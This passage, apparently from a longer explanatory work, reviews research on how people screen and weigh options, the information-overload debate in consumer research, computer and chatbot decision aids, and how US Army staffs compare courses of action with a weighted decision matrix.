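In general, early information had less influence than late information, whether or not people had screened anything. When an event other than screening split the task into two parts, early information had almost no influence, but repeating it at the time of the evaluation restored its effect. When the task was split by removing unattractive options, early information had almost no influence even if it was repeated. The same thing happened when someone else had done the screening. Forgetting can't easily explain this, because the repetition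 put the information in front of people again.

Chakravarti, Janiszewski and Ülkümen (2006), in *The neglect of prescreening information*, found a similar effect in four experiments. In the first, people who screened options made systematically different choices from people who didn't. The second showed that screening shifts people's emphasis to information they receive afterwards. The last two traced the neglect of screening information to people grouping the remaining options together as acceptable. According to Ge's (2008) description of these results in *Losing the Battle to Win the War*, the remaining options then seem more alike on the attributes used for screening, so those attributes seem less useful for choosing between them.

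People can use an attribute to screen options and then ignore how much the remaining options differ on it. Suppose the person screens the four plans on safety, with a cutoff of 60. This eliminates D and leaves A, B and C as "safe enough". If the person then ignores safety, the other three attributes give A 21 points, B 34 and C 36.5. C still wins, but its lead over B shrinks from 12.5 points to 2.5. If B's speed score were 70 instead of 55, B would win with 37 points, although C would still lead by 9.5 if safety counted. Safety has the largest weight, but the person ignores a 25-point difference on it because they already used it for screening.

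The remaining options still differ in safety. Their scores run from 60 to 90, compared with 45 to 90 before the screen, so two thirds of the range remains. Giving safety somewhat less weight after screening would make sense if these options were nearly equal on it.

Ge tested whether a seller could gain by holding back good news until after the screen. Participants chose apartments for exchange students whose preferences they knew. They narrowed four apartments, each with nine attributes, to two and then chose one, earning 25 cents whenever they picked one of the best. In most of the experiments, two of the four were equally good, but some good news about one of them arrived only after the screen. The seven experiments showed that this delay can make people more likely to choose an apartment, even an inferior one. Holding back too much good news made people less likely to choose the apartment,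 because it was less likely to survive the screen. These results fit the idea that people neglect screening information, but Ge also considered other explanations, such as late news drawing more attention to the apartment it describes.

### Do people really work in two stages?

If people screened and compared options in two separate stages, an eye tracker would show them checking each option on one or two attributes, then looking only at the options that passed. Some evidence roughly fits this pattern. Bettman and Park's participants read mostly by attribute at first and mostly by option later, and Timmermans found more use of absolute standards early in a decision.

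In other records, the process is less orderly. Reisen and colleagues' students often opened boxes for phones that their own rule should already have eliminated. Russo and Rosen's participants moved back and forth between pairs of cars. *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making* (Wedel, Pieters and van der Lans, 2022) treats switching between tasks and strategies as central to how people decide. It shows the eye movements of four people looking for a particular perfume on a shopping website. Each person's looks clustered on single products, with longer jumps between clusters. This task is simpler than choosing, but Wedel and colleagues note that eye movements during choices are similar and often considerably more elaborate.

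A person might read down the cost column, notice option C, read along its row and return to the cost column before rejecting anything. Screening and comparison are therefore better understood as a change of emphasis than as stages in a fixed order. Hauser and Wernerfelt had no direct evidence for their assumption that people first build a set one option at a time and then compare all the options in it.

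This uncertainty also makes it unclear how widely people neglect information used for screening. People who move back and forth may never treat cost as settled, so they may be less likely to ignore it later. A shortlist prepared by someone else creates a much clearer break, and Van Zee and colleagues found that people neglected the screening information in that case too.

### Screens that lose less

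A person who can't weigh every option can still choose a screen that is less likely to remove the best one. The table assumes that they then weigh the remaining options on every attribute, including the one they used for screening.

| Screen | Plans kept | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of at least 50 | B, D | D |
| Cost of at least 40 | B, C, D | C |
| No more than one score below 50 | B, C, D | C |
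| Remove dominated plans only | A, B, C, D | C |
| Cost of at least 50, then a second look at near misses | B, D, then C | C |

Loose cutoffs keep options that narrowly miss a standard. The third row is based on Beach's idea, which Ge describes, that people count an option's failures and reject it when there are too many. A single failure then doesn't eliminate an option, but its strengths still don't count during the screen. People have to read more scores and compare more remaining options than they would with a single cutoff.

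Removing only dominated options preserves every trade-off, since a dominated option can't have the highest total under any set of positive weights. In the earlier example, this screen would remove plan E, which C beats on every attribute, but none of the original four plans. The screen becomes nearly useless as attributes multiply. If scores on different attributes are unrelated, it removes about two options on average from a table of eight options and four attributes. With eight attributes, it removes only about one option for every five tables of eight options. It also requires a lot of reading, because the person has to compare pairs of options on several attributes.

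A person can take a second look at rejected options to consider their strengths without weighing them all at the start. After choosing D, they would go back to C, which missed the cost cutoff by five points, and find that it beats D by four points overall. They could skip A, which missed by 20. But the size of the miss is only a rough guide to which options are worth revisiting, and one that failed badly on cost may still be the best.

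After any of these screens, a person may still ignore the screening attribute when comparing the remaining options. Showing them the cost scores again may not be enough, since repetition didn't help in Van Zee and colleagues' experiments. Writing out a weighted total for each remaining option would ensure that the comparison includes cost, but a person who already considers them all cheap enough might give cost too little weight.

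## Does more information make choices worse?

If people can screen out options and ignore attributes, extra information should do them little harm. Consumer researchers have disagreed since 1974 about whether it makes choices worse, partly because they disagree about how to tell a good choice from a bad one.

### The first experiments

In the early 1970s, American consumer advocates wanted product labels to disclose more. In 1974, Jacoby, Speller and Kohn tested whether shoppers could use the extra information. Mosteller (2007) writes in *Online Product Information Load* that this was the first marketing experiment on information load, which the researchers defined by the number of brands and the number of attributes per brand. Students chose among 4, 8 or 12 brands with 2, 4 or 6 attributes each, so they had 8 to 72 scores to read.

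The researchers counted a choice as correct if the student chose the brand closest to their own description of an ideal brand. For example, if a student's ideal detergent scores 8 for cleaning and 6 for gentleness, a brand that scores 7 and 6 is one point away, and a brand that scores 8 and 2 is four points away. If both attributes matter equally, the first brand is the correct choice.

The researchers reported that students chose correctly less often when the information load was high. But students were more satisfied when they had more brands, and more certain that they had chosen the best one when they had more attributes.

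In a second experiment, reported in *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, Jacoby, Speller and Berning (1974) tested 192 housewives with up to 16 brands and 16 attributes. The participants took longer and chose less accurately as the amount of information increased. Jacoby and colleagues concluded that the results "tend to confirm" a limit on how much information consumers can use effectively.

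### Correcting for chance

Critics replied within months. Summers asked in his paper's title whether less information is better, and Russo titled his reply *More Information Is Better*. Pilli and Mazzon (2016), in *Information overload, choice deferral, and moderating role of need for cognition*, credit Russo, Wilkie and later work by Malhotra with two objections.

One objection is that guessing works less well when there are more brands. Someone who picks at random finds the best of 4 brands 25 percent of the time, but the best of 12 only 8.3 percent of the time. The share of correct choices can therefore fall even if people choose just as skilfully. A common correction measures how far people get from guessing to perfect accuracy:

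corrected accuracy = (share correct − share expected from guessing) / (1 − share expected from guessing)

Suppose 60 percent of people choose correctly among 4 brands. The table compares this with two invented results for 12 brands.

| | 4 brands | 12 brands, smaller fall | 12 brands, larger fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 60% | 55% | 45% |
| Share expected from guessing | 25% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
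| Corrected accuracy | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Share correct as a multiple of guessing | 2.4 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

With the smaller fall, people chose better among 12 brands on either measure, although fewer of them found the best one. With the larger fall, the answer depends on how we correct for guessing. People closed less of the gap between guessing and always choosing the best brand, but they beat guessing by a much larger factor.

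The other objection is that brands and attributes are not interchangeable units of information. Jacoby and colleagues measured total load by multiplying the number of brands by the number of attributes. On that measure, 4 brands with 12 attributes each are as demanding as 12 brands with 4 attributes each, because both tables have 48 scores. But a random guess is three times as likely to be right with 4 brands as with 12, and people may read the two tables differently.

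Counting correct choices also ignores how good the options are. In the earlier example of normally distributed values, the best of 4 options was worth 10.3 points more than the average option. On the same assumptions, the second best of 12 is worth 11.2 points more than the average option. Jacoby's measure counts choosing the second best of 12 as an error, but someone who does so will on average be better off than someone who finds the best of 4. Relative accuracy doesn't solve this, because it compares each choice only with the other options in the same set.

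None of this explains a fall in accuracy when the number of attributes rises but the number of brands doesn't, because the chance of guessing correctly stays the same. Jacoby replied to Russo in 1975, and the argument continued into the 1980s.

### Ten options or fifteen attributes

Malhotra (1982) corrected for the number of options and tested a much wider range. He gave people 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 options, each with 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 attributes. According to Pilli and Mazzon, accuracy fell when he raised the number of options from 5 to 10 and the number of attributes from 10 to 15, but stayed roughly level beyond those points.

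Malhotra tested only multiples of five, so accuracy could begin to fall anywhere from six to ten options, or from eleven to fifteen attributes. People nevertheless often cite ten options and fifteen attributes as the limits of what a consumer can handle. Accuracy also stopped falling, although 25 attributes should have been worse than 15 if people were trying and failing to take everything in. It makes more sense that they had begun to ignore the excess, as participants in Spinks and Mortimer's eye-tracking study seemed to do.

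Malhotra found that the number of options and the number of attributes each had a separate effect, with no sign that extra attributes were harder to handle when there were more options. But Mosteller points out that each combination was tested on only 12 people, perhaps too few to detect such an interaction. If half of a group of 12 choose correctly, the standard error of that share is about 14 percentage points.

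In 1984 Jacoby returned to the dispute in *Perspectives on Information Overload*. He argued that people can be overloaded in an experiment but usually won't be when they shop, because they choose what to look at and stop well before they reach their limit. *Consumer choice and information* (1983) reports experiments that partly support him. Overload could clearly occur, but the participants seemed able to ignore information they didn't need or want.

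People who stop reading early can still choose badly. In the 1970s, researchers were already asking whether people were overloaded, or whether they adapted by attending to less information and chose worse as a result. Someone who reads six of sixteen attributes may feel no strain, but whether they choose well depends on which six they read. The hospital managers, for example, weren't overloaded, but they stopped before reaching the risk index.

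### Quantity and quality

Adding attributes to a list usually changes their average importance as well as the list's length. Suppose a buyer rates the importance of three attributes at 9, 8 and 7 out of 10, which averages 8. Adding a fourth attribute rated 8 leaves the average unchanged, but adding one rated 2 lowers it to 6.5. If the buyer chooses worse in the second case, the cause may be the extra reading or distraction by a trivial attribute.

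Keller and Staelin tried to separate these effects in 1987 by varying the quantity of information and its quality, meaning how important it was to the person. According to Mosteller, people chose less accurately and felt less confident when they had more attributes of the same average quality. Better information, by itself, improved their choices and made them more confident, but it helped only up to a point.

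Meyer and Johnson (1989) argued in *Information Overload and the Nonrobustness of Linear Models* that Keller and Staelin's results were not clear evidence of overload, because the method could have produced similar results even if consumers could process unlimited information.

This can happen when researchers judge choices against a weighted sum but the value of one attribute depends on another, as with speed and reversibility in the hospital example. Researchers may then count a choice as an error even though the buyer considered everything and chose correctly. There are 6 pairs of attributes that could be linked this way when there are 4 attributes, and 66 when there are 12. The weighted sum may therefore become a less accurate standard as the number of attributes grows, which would make people appear to choose worse when they don't.

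Keller and Staelin (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Assessing Biases in Measuring Decision Effectiveness and Information Overload*. The problem with the standard for judging choices applies equally to Jacoby's experiments, which relied on an ideal brand that people had described in advance.

### Same size, different difficulty

Two tables of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they are to use. Lurie (2004) argues in *Decision Making in Information-Rich Environments* that counting options and attributes leaves out the structure of the information and may therefore mispredict overload. He measured the amount of information with information theory, whose unit is the bit. For one attribute, the number of bits is

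H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of options at each level of the attribute and the sum runs over all the levels.

Suppose nine plans are rated low, medium or high on safety. If three plans have each rating, safety carries 1.58 bits of information. If seven plans are rated medium, one low and one high, it carries 0.99 bits. A table of four attributes with the even split holds 6.3 bits, while one with the uneven split holds 3.9, although both have 36 scores. The second table is easier because the reader can see that seven plans in each column are alike and two stand out.

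In two experiments, Lurie found that this measure predicted overload better than the usual counts. He also simulated decision rules on many different tables and found that the structure of the information affected overload by changing how much processing it required.

His result helps explain why thresholds from one experiment carry over poorly to another. Ten options that are nearly all alike on most attributes may be easier to choose among than six that differ on everything. However, the measure ignores how much each attribute matters, and it treats the difference between low and medium safety as just as large as the difference between low and high.

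Similarity can also make a choice harder. Helgeson and Ursic (1993), whose experiment Mosteller describes, gave people four or eight options with four or eight attributes each, and also varied how similar the options and the attributes were. People took longer and chose less accurately when there were more attributes or when the options were alike. They also took longer when there were more options. Errors matter less when the options are alike, though, because someone who confuses two nearly identical options loses very little.

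### Worse choices, less satisfaction and no choice at all

From 2000 onwards, most researchers asked instead whether people with many options are less happy with their choice or put it off, which is called choice overload. The best-known example is Iyengar and Lepper's jam experiment, which Collins describes in *Not the jam study again*. The researchers set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams on two Saturdays. Of the people who passed, 60 percent stopped at the larger display and 40 percent at the smaller one. But only 3 percent of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with almost 30 percent at the smaller one. Out of every 1,000 people who passed, about 18 bought jam from the larger display and nearly 120 from the smaller one.

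These figures pose a problem for economic theory, as Pilli and Mazzon explain, though they don't show whether anyone chose the wrong jam. If people pick whatever has the highest value, and "none of these" is one of the possibilities, adding options should make them put off choosing less often, or at least no more often, because each new option is another chance for something to beat "none". Pilli and Mazzon varied the numbers of options and attributes separately and found signs of overload that this theory doesn't predict. Options and attributes had different effects on whether people put off the choice, and the effects depended on how much a person enjoys thinking.

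Findings on satisfaction are mixed. Jacoby's students were more satisfied when they had more brands to choose from, but Malhotra and later Haynes found that people with more options were less satisfied. Iyengar and Lepper found that people enjoyed choosing from a larger set but were less satisfied after consuming what they had chosen. In a 2009 experiment by Dar-Nimrod and colleagues, larger sets reduced satisfaction only among maximisers, people who look for the best option rather than one that is good enough.

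The meta-analysis *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments and found that having more options had an average effect of almost zero. Individual results varied widely, with many large effects in opposite directions. A later meta-analysis, *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015), therefore examined conditions that might explain the variation. It found more overload when the task was difficult, the set of options was complex, people were unsure what they wanted, and people wanted to minimise their effort. It found a significant overall effect after accounting for these conditions.

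The two results are compatible, since harm in one setting and benefit in another can average to zero. However, Chernev and colleagues looked for their conditions in existing experiments, so only new experiments can show how well those conditions predict overload. Their measures were satisfaction or confidence, regret, putting off the choice and switching to another option. None of these shows whether people picked a worse option, which was Jacoby's original question. Someone who puts off a decision may even do better by waiting.

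A few studies measure the quality of choices directly. Mosteller had 268 American adults search for consumer electronics on a website. They made worse choices when there were more products. The number of features affected their choices by changing how much mental effort the task seemed to take. Mosteller also describes an experiment by Suri, Long and Monroe, who showed people 7 or 19 options on a single screen. With 19 options, even highly motivated people seemed to take a high price as a sign of high value.

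Buyers and sellers may also be best served by different amounts of information. *Too Much Information?* presents a mathematical model of a consumer who must spend effort checking each piece of information about a product. In this model, an intermediate amount is best for the consumer, and it may be less than the amount that makes a purchase most likely.

### Does more information make people overconfident?

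In his 1982 review, Payne concluded that people given more information about each option generally chose worse but felt more confident in their judgment. An experiment reported in *Decision Quality and Information Load* (1987) had the same result. If more information can make people more confident while making their choices worse, people who have read a great deal can't judge how well they have chosen by how certain they feel.

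More information doesn't always make people more confident. Keller and Staelin found that people became less confident when they had more attributes of the same quality, and Scammon found in 1977 that people given more attributes were less certain. In a 2003 study by Chernev, people who knew what they wanted were more confident when they chose from a large set, while people who didn't know were more confident when they chose from a small one. This difference disappeared when they chose a second time.

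The way researchers measure confidence may matter too. *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities* describes an experiment in which some people gave a low and a high value for an unknown quantity, with a 5 percent chance that the truth lay below the low value and a 5 percent chance that it lay above the high one. The true value should then fall inside the range 90 percent of the time. People made their ranges too narrow, a sign of overconfidence. But those with more information gave wider ranges and predicted more accurately, so they were less overconfident.

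### What each side got right

The critics were right that a lower share of correct choices doesn't by itself show that extra options do harm. Malhotra still found a fall in accuracy after correcting for chance. But even a real loss of accuracy may be worth accepting if the larger set contains better options.

Jacoby and colleagues have a stronger case on attributes. The correction for chance doesn't affect it, and some of the best evidence comes from outside shopping. *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality*, by Hwang, Lin and Lin, combined 31 experiments on predicting bankruptcy. Researchers can check these predictions against what happened to the company without first working out what the person prefers, which avoids the kind of problem Meyer and Johnson identified. Decisions were worse when people received more varied information or repeated information. The second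 finding is especially telling, because repetition gives people more to read but nothing new to consider.

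## Can a machine do the weighing for the person?

A computer can easily do much of the work that makes full weighing hard, such as remembering scores and multiplying them by weights. A decision aid is a program that takes over some of this work. It can keep the whole table in view, sort the options by one attribute, remove those that miss a cutoff, or calculate weighted totals.

These functions can lead to different choices from the same table. With the four plans, sorting by safety favours A, filtering on cost can leave only B and D, and weighted totals favour C. Zhang and Pu point out in *Performance Evaluation of Consumer Decision Support Systems* (2006) that the ranked list shopping websites commonly offer is a lexicographic rule. A designer who makes one function easier to use than the others may therefore influence what people choose.

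### People use the rule that the aid makes easy

Designers of decision aids traditionally assumed that people with more computing power would analyse problems more deeply and so decide better. Todd and Benbasat (1992), in *The Use of Information in Decision-Making*, report that studies had not supported this assumption. A year earlier, in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Computer Based Decision Aids*, they wrote that the field had no strong theory for predicting how an aid would affect decisions.

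Todd's 1988 dissertation, *An experimental investigation of the impact of computer based decision aids*, tested whether people use an aid to make the best choice they can or to save effort. In the first two of three experiments, people thought aloud while they chose, some with an aid and some without. They chose from 5 or 10 options in the first experiment and from 10 or 20 in the second.

In both experiments, the aid changed which decision rule people used, and the effect was stronger with the larger sets. In the second experiment, almost everyone with the aid used elimination by aspects, while those without it used the conjunctive rule. The amount of information people processed did not differ significantly, so those with the aid don't seem to have used the effort they saved to examine more of it.

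The aid changed how people applied cutoffs. People with it applied each cutoff to all the remaining options, presumably because the aid made that easy. People without it also rejected options on cutoffs, but they checked one option at a time, so the aid didn't replace a strategy of weighing everything.

People might have avoided weighing only because the aid gave them too little help with it. So in the third experiment, Todd made the additive difference rule easier to use and elimination harder. People adapted again, and there was some evidence that they would use additive rules if the effort was low enough.

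Todd and Benbasat later generalized this into a proposition, which *Perceived Effort Saved's Influence* quotes. If an aid makes a more accurate rule at least as easy to use as a simpler one, people should adopt the more accurate rule and choose better. *Evaluating the Impact of DSS, Cognitive Effort, and Incentives on Strategy Selection* therefore examines how designers can guide people towards better rules by changing the effort each rule takes.

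Chu and Spires (2000) object that saving effort isn't enough by itself to change people's rules, because people also consider how good a decision each rule leads to. The two accounts predict different behaviour in the earlier example of net benefit. With eight plans, full weighing was worth 90 points minus 40 for effort, and elimination was worth 70 minus 10. If an aid reduces the effort of weighing to 25, weighing has the higher net benefit, 65 to 60, so someone who considers both effort and quality would switch to it. Someone who only wanted to save effort would keep eliminating until the effort of weighing fell below 10. Todd's third experiment fits both accounts. Researchers could separate them by making weighing easier in small steps and recording when people switch.

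The same issue arises in online shopping, where Häubl and Trifts (2000) studied interactive decision aids in *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments*. *The effects of incorporating compensatory choice strategies* (2007) compared three web-based aids, which used weighted totals, equal weights and elimination. People found the first two, which are compensatory, more accurate, more satisfactory and less effortful than the elimination aid. Elimination may therefore lose its main attraction when a computer does the arithmetic. The compensatory aids also matched people's stated preferences better, though this may be partly because a weighted total is calculated from those preferences.

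### The effort of stating preferences

Before an aid can calculate weighted totals, the person has to tell it what they want. *Effort and Accuracy Analysis of Choice Strategies for Electronic Product Catalogs* (Zhang and Pu, 2005) calls this work elicitation effort and adds it to the effort and accuracy that Payne and colleagues had measured. It counts one unit for each basic action, such as filling in a value, answering a question or clicking a button.

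In one example, a person fully weighs four options with three attributes each. Without an aid, this takes 48 mental steps, not counting moves from one value to the next. With an aid, the person enters two weights and accepts the result. The person doesn't need to enter the third weight because the three add up to 1.

The example makes the aid look better than it usually is, because it assumes every attribute already has a score on a common scale. In their simulations, Zhang and Pu also count the work of creating that scale. For the hospital's records system, a manager might have to name the cost that lies halfway in value between $2 million and $4 million. If the answer is $2.8 million, the manager then finds the halfway points on either side of it. The manager therefore gives three inputs for each attribute, plus one for its weight.

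The table compares how many steps full weighing takes by hand, calculated from the earlier formula, with how many inputs an aid would need, assuming four inputs per attribute.

| Options × attributes | Steps by hand | Inputs to an aid |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 400 | 32 |
| 16 × 8 | 800 | 32 |
| 8 × 16 | 784 | 64 |

Doubling either the options or the attributes roughly doubles the work of weighing them by hand. With an aid, extra options add no work for the person if someone has already entered the options' scores, but the person must still enter four inputs for every extra attribute. A person with an aid therefore has little reason to eliminate options early, but still has a reason to leave attributes out.

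Shortcuts also reduce the input a person must give. With ten attributes, full weighing takes 40 inputs, equal weights take 30, and satisficing takes 10, one cutoff per attribute. The lexicographic rule needs only an order of importance, and the majority rule needs no input. Zhang and Pu ran each rule on 500 random problems of each size, with 5 to 25 attributes and 10 to 10,000 options. With ten attributes and 1,000 options, the majority rule achieved more than half of the possible gain over random choice.

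They also propose a combination called C4. The computer runs four shortcuts, including elimination and the lexicographic rule, and shows the person up to four winners to weigh in full. With ten attributes and 1,000 options, C4 achieved over 75 percent relative accuracy using about 40 percent of the inputs that full weighing requires. The person still has to weigh the finalists, which takes about 248 steps by hand if there are four. Like other screening, C4 can also discard a good option, since the person never sees one that is good on every attribute but wins under none of the four shortcuts.

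The accuracy of these rules depends on what counts as a good choice. In their 2006 simulations with 1,000 options, Zhang and Pu found that equal weights achieved over 90 percent relative accuracy when measured by the value of the chosen option. The figure was below 50 percent when only the best option counted. Equal weights usually led to a good product, but often not to the same one as full weighing.

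In all these figures, each input counts as equally demanding, which Zhang and Pu admit is imprecise because clicking a button is much easier than deciding how much safety matters. They also accept that full weighing can go wrong in practice because people can't fully express their preferences as weights and scores.

The questions used to obtain weights can also affect an aid's recommendation. In the road safety experiment by Tversky and colleagues, people favoured one programme when they chose directly and another when they filled in a missing number. An aid that took its weights from the missing-number answers would recommend the programme that most people rejected in a direct choice. Its arithmetic would be correct, so checking it wouldn't reveal the problem.

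### Negotiating with an AI system over more issues

In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested whether a display can help people when the number of attributes grows. Thirty-two people played tenants negotiating a rental agreement with an AI landlord, which ran on OpenAI's older GPT-4 model. The two sides had to agree on one, three, five or seven issues, such as which utilities the rent included. Each issue had seven possible terms, so there were 7 possible agreements with one issue, 343 with three, and 823,543 with seven.

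Tenants could always see how many points each term was worth to them, but not what it was worth to the landlord. All issues counted equally. Each negotiation was limited to 15 rounds or 15 minutes, and tenants could earn a bonus of up to $30 for doing well. Everyone negotiated at all four sizes without the display, then again with it.

The display estimated which terms the landlord would accept. For each issue, it started by giving all seven terms the same probability. If the landlord proposed the fourth term, the program multiplied that term's probability by up to 0.8, its neighbours' by 0.4 and the others' by 0.1, then rescaled them to add up to 1. In the simplest case, this gave the fourth term a probability of .40, each neighbour .20 and each of the others .05. A second identical offer raised the fourth term to .64. The full calculation also accounted for the range of earlier offers and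 how consistent the landlord had been. A grid highlighted in green the terms that were good for the tenant and that the landlord seemed likely to accept. A bar above it summarised how far the two sides had converged.

The table shows how much the tenants' payoff, as a share of the maximum possible, fell as issues were added. The figures are effect sizes in standard deviations (Cohen's d), and a negative figure means the payoff rose.

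| Increase in issues | Fall without the display | Fall with the display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | −0.67 | −0.19 |
| 3 to 5 | 1.12 | 0.18 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.97 | 0.23 |

Without the display, payoff fell by a large and statistically significant amount from three issues to five, and again from five to seven. The rise from one issue to three just missed significance. With the display, none of these changes was significant. The display had a large overall effect on payoff (partial eta squared = .66), and that effect depended on the number of issues (partial eta squared = .27).

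Parmar and Silpasuwanchai also measured how far each agreement was from the nearest one that neither side could improve without hurting the other. The display reduced this distance by 12.4 points with seven issues, 8.9 with five, 5.5 with three and only 0.1 with one. It also lowered the mental demand tenants reported and made them more confident. The effect on time is unclear, because the paper describes the negotiations as shorter in its results section and longer in its discussion.

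Practice may explain part of the improvement, because everyone negotiated first without the display and then with it. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order because people who had seen the display could not then negotiate as if they hadn't. A second group that negotiated without the display both times would have shown how much people improve with practice alone.

The experiment also doesn't show that people can weigh only three attributes. The tenants had to work out what the landlord wanted while keeping track of changing offers, which a person choosing among finished plans doesn't have to do. Because all issues counted equally, nobody had to decide how much the rent mattered compared with the utilities. The display helped with memory and with guessing the landlord's preferences, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an aid can obtain the right weights.

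### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

An aid can also answer questions in ordinary language. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model with a dashboard of charts and filters. Both used the same invented data about a factory. The researchers assigned 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries to one of the two tools, and each manager completed three tasks. The easiest was to find the day with the lowest consumption. The harder tasks required finding and combining more information.

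The table shows estimates from the researchers' statistical models. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1. The last column shows how much higher the workload was with the dashboard, on the model's scale.

| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Seconds, chatbot | Seconds, dashboard | Extra workload with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | .93 | .86 | 81 | 118 | 1.74 |
| Middle | .87 | .83 | 209 | 181 | 0.91 |
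| Hardest | .47 | .50 | 380 | 339 | 0.78 |

Managers with the chatbot were faster and somewhat more accurate on the easiest task. On the other two, the differences in speed and accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Managers found all three tasks less demanding with the chatbot, though the difference was smaller on the harder ones. On the hardest task, they felt less strain without being clearly more accurate, so they couldn't have judged their performance by how much strain they felt.

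Figliè and colleagues suggest that the chatbot lost its advantage because it gave information one answer at a time. Managers had to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them, much as people using Mouselab have to remember the boxes they have opened, while the dashboard kept several figures in view. However, everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness may also have affected the results. The tasks had correct answers that didn't depend on the manager's priorities, so the experiment tests how well people find and combine information more than how they make trade-offs.

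The managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's. They were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could first check its information with another tool. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the chatbot and the dashboard, so that people can ask a question and then inspect the evidence. The researchers only asked managers what they would be willing to do, so the study doesn't show how often managers would check the chatbot's answers in practice.

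### What if the aid leaves something out?

The main objection to relying on an aid is that it can weigh only the attributes it has, using weights that someone gave it or that it inferred. If it lacks an important attribute, every option's total will be wrong, and nobody can tell from the totals. When a person ignores reversibility in the table of four plans, a colleague may notice the unused column of scores, but an aid that never had the column leaves no scores for the colleague to notice.

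Suppose the aid ranks C first and D second, but nobody has entered how much extra work each plan creates for staff. If workload deserves a weight of .1, the other weights must shrink by a tenth, and C's lead falls from 4 points to 3.6. D then overtakes C if it scores more than 36 points higher on workload.

One reply is that the aid can test whether its ranking depends on the exact weights. For C and D it does, since moving slightly more than .05 of the weight from safety to cost puts D first. Few people could say with confidence that safety deserves .40 and not .34, so the check shows them that the choice is close. But the missing attribute has a weight of zero in every version, so a plan could come first under all reasonable weights for the listed attributes and still be the wrong choice.

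The aid could report how important a missing attribute would have to be to change the result. If the leading option is ahead of another by L points, and scores run from 0 to 100, a missing attribute can reverse their order only if its weight is more than

L / (100 + L)

A missing attribute would need a weight of just under .04 to erase C's 4-point lead over D, so even a minor omission could matter. Erasing a 20-point lead would require a weight of about .17. This calculation assumes the largest possible difference between the options on the missing attribute, so most omissions would need more weight. It also assumes that the other scores are right and that the value of one attribute doesn't depend on another, unlike in the hospital example, where the value of speed depended on reversibility.

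The aid can also show what produced the ranking by listing how much each attribute adds to or subtracts from C's lead over D. A reviewer can then see that C wins because of safety and can question that score or its weight. But the breakdown covers only the attributes included in the aid. Slovic's concreteness principle suggests that people will concentrate on these, so a detailed explanation may even make them less likely to think of one that is missing.

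The most direct remedy for a missing attribute is to let the person add it. By Zhang and Pu's count, adding an attribute takes four inputs, and someone also has to find a score for every option. With eight plans, that is twelve entries, some of which may need research. Accepting the existing ranking takes one click. If people use whatever the aid makes easiest, as Todd's experiments suggest, many will accept the ranking even when they could add to it.

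The person also has to think of the attribute, which may be easier before the aid's list draws their attention to other attributes. Researchers could test this by removing an attribute that people care about from a table and asking half of them to write down what matters before they see the table. If that half noticed the missing attribute more often, an aid could ask for the person's own list first and then show which items it can't score.

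## How do military staffs compare courses of action?

The US Army has tried for decades to make people weigh plans in full by giving them a set procedure, the military decision-making process. A staff, the officers who plan for a commander, draws up several candidate plans, called courses of action, then tests and compares them.

The U.S. Army's 1997 manual *Staff Organization and Operations* lists seven planning steps: receive the mission, analyse it, develop courses of action, analyse them, compare them, obtain the commander's approval for one, and write the orders. Since 2022 the Army has printed its planning instructions in field manual FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a paper on planning for large-scale combat, cites a newer edition from November 2024.

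In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired major who has taught the process, gives the doctrinal number of courses of action as three. In *Planning*, Esli Pitts (2025), a retired colonel who trained staffs in Germany, also allows for a staff that develops only one.

### Five tests and a war game

A course of action must pass five tests before the staff compares it with the others. It must be suitable (it does what the mission requires), feasible (the unit has the resources or can get them), acceptable (the likely result justifies the losses and risks), complete (it covers the whole operation) and distinguishable (it differs substantively from the other plans). The tests work as a conjunctive rule, but distinguishability depends on the other plans, so a staff may drop a sound plan because it is too similar to another.

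Brender says that planners often struggle to make their plans distinguishable from one another. He advises listing several ways to counter each risk before designing any plan. For example, a unit can deal with enemy air defences by shelling them or by tricking the enemy into looking elsewhere, and each method leads to a different plan.

The staff then war-games each plan, talking through the operation step by step to find what could go wrong. In Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria* training script, before the war game starts, the commander names six criteria for the final comparison: tempo, risk, supply, political considerations, effect on the enemy's main sources of strength, and casualties. Naming them first makes it harder for the staff to pick criteria afterwards that favour a plan they already like.

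Brender recommends only two to four criteria, preferably three. A staff comparing three plans on three criteria has nine scores to weigh. Weighing every score is manageable largely because the procedure keeps the table small.

### How the decision matrix works

In the comparison step, the staff ranks the plans on each criterion, multiplies each rank by the criterion's weight and adds up the results for each plan. First place counts as 1, so the plan with the lowest total ranks best.

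Suppose a brigade has to reach a bridge that enemy air defences protect. It can rush there, suppress the air defences with artillery, or deceive the enemy about where it is going. The 60 and 30 minutes in the table come from an example of Brender's, and the other figures are invented. Ranks are in brackets.

| Criterion | Weight | Rush | Suppress | Deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to reach the bridge | 4 | 10 (1) | 11 (2) | 14 (3) |
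| Minutes free of air-defence fire | 2 | 10 (3) | 60 (1) | 30 (2) |
| Fuel, in thousands of gallons | 1 | 28 (2) | 30 (3) | 20 (1) |
| Weighted total of ranks | | 12 | 13 | 17 |

Rush wins by one point. If the commander raises the weight of protection against air-defence fire from 2 to 3, the totals become 15, 14 and 19, and Suppress wins.

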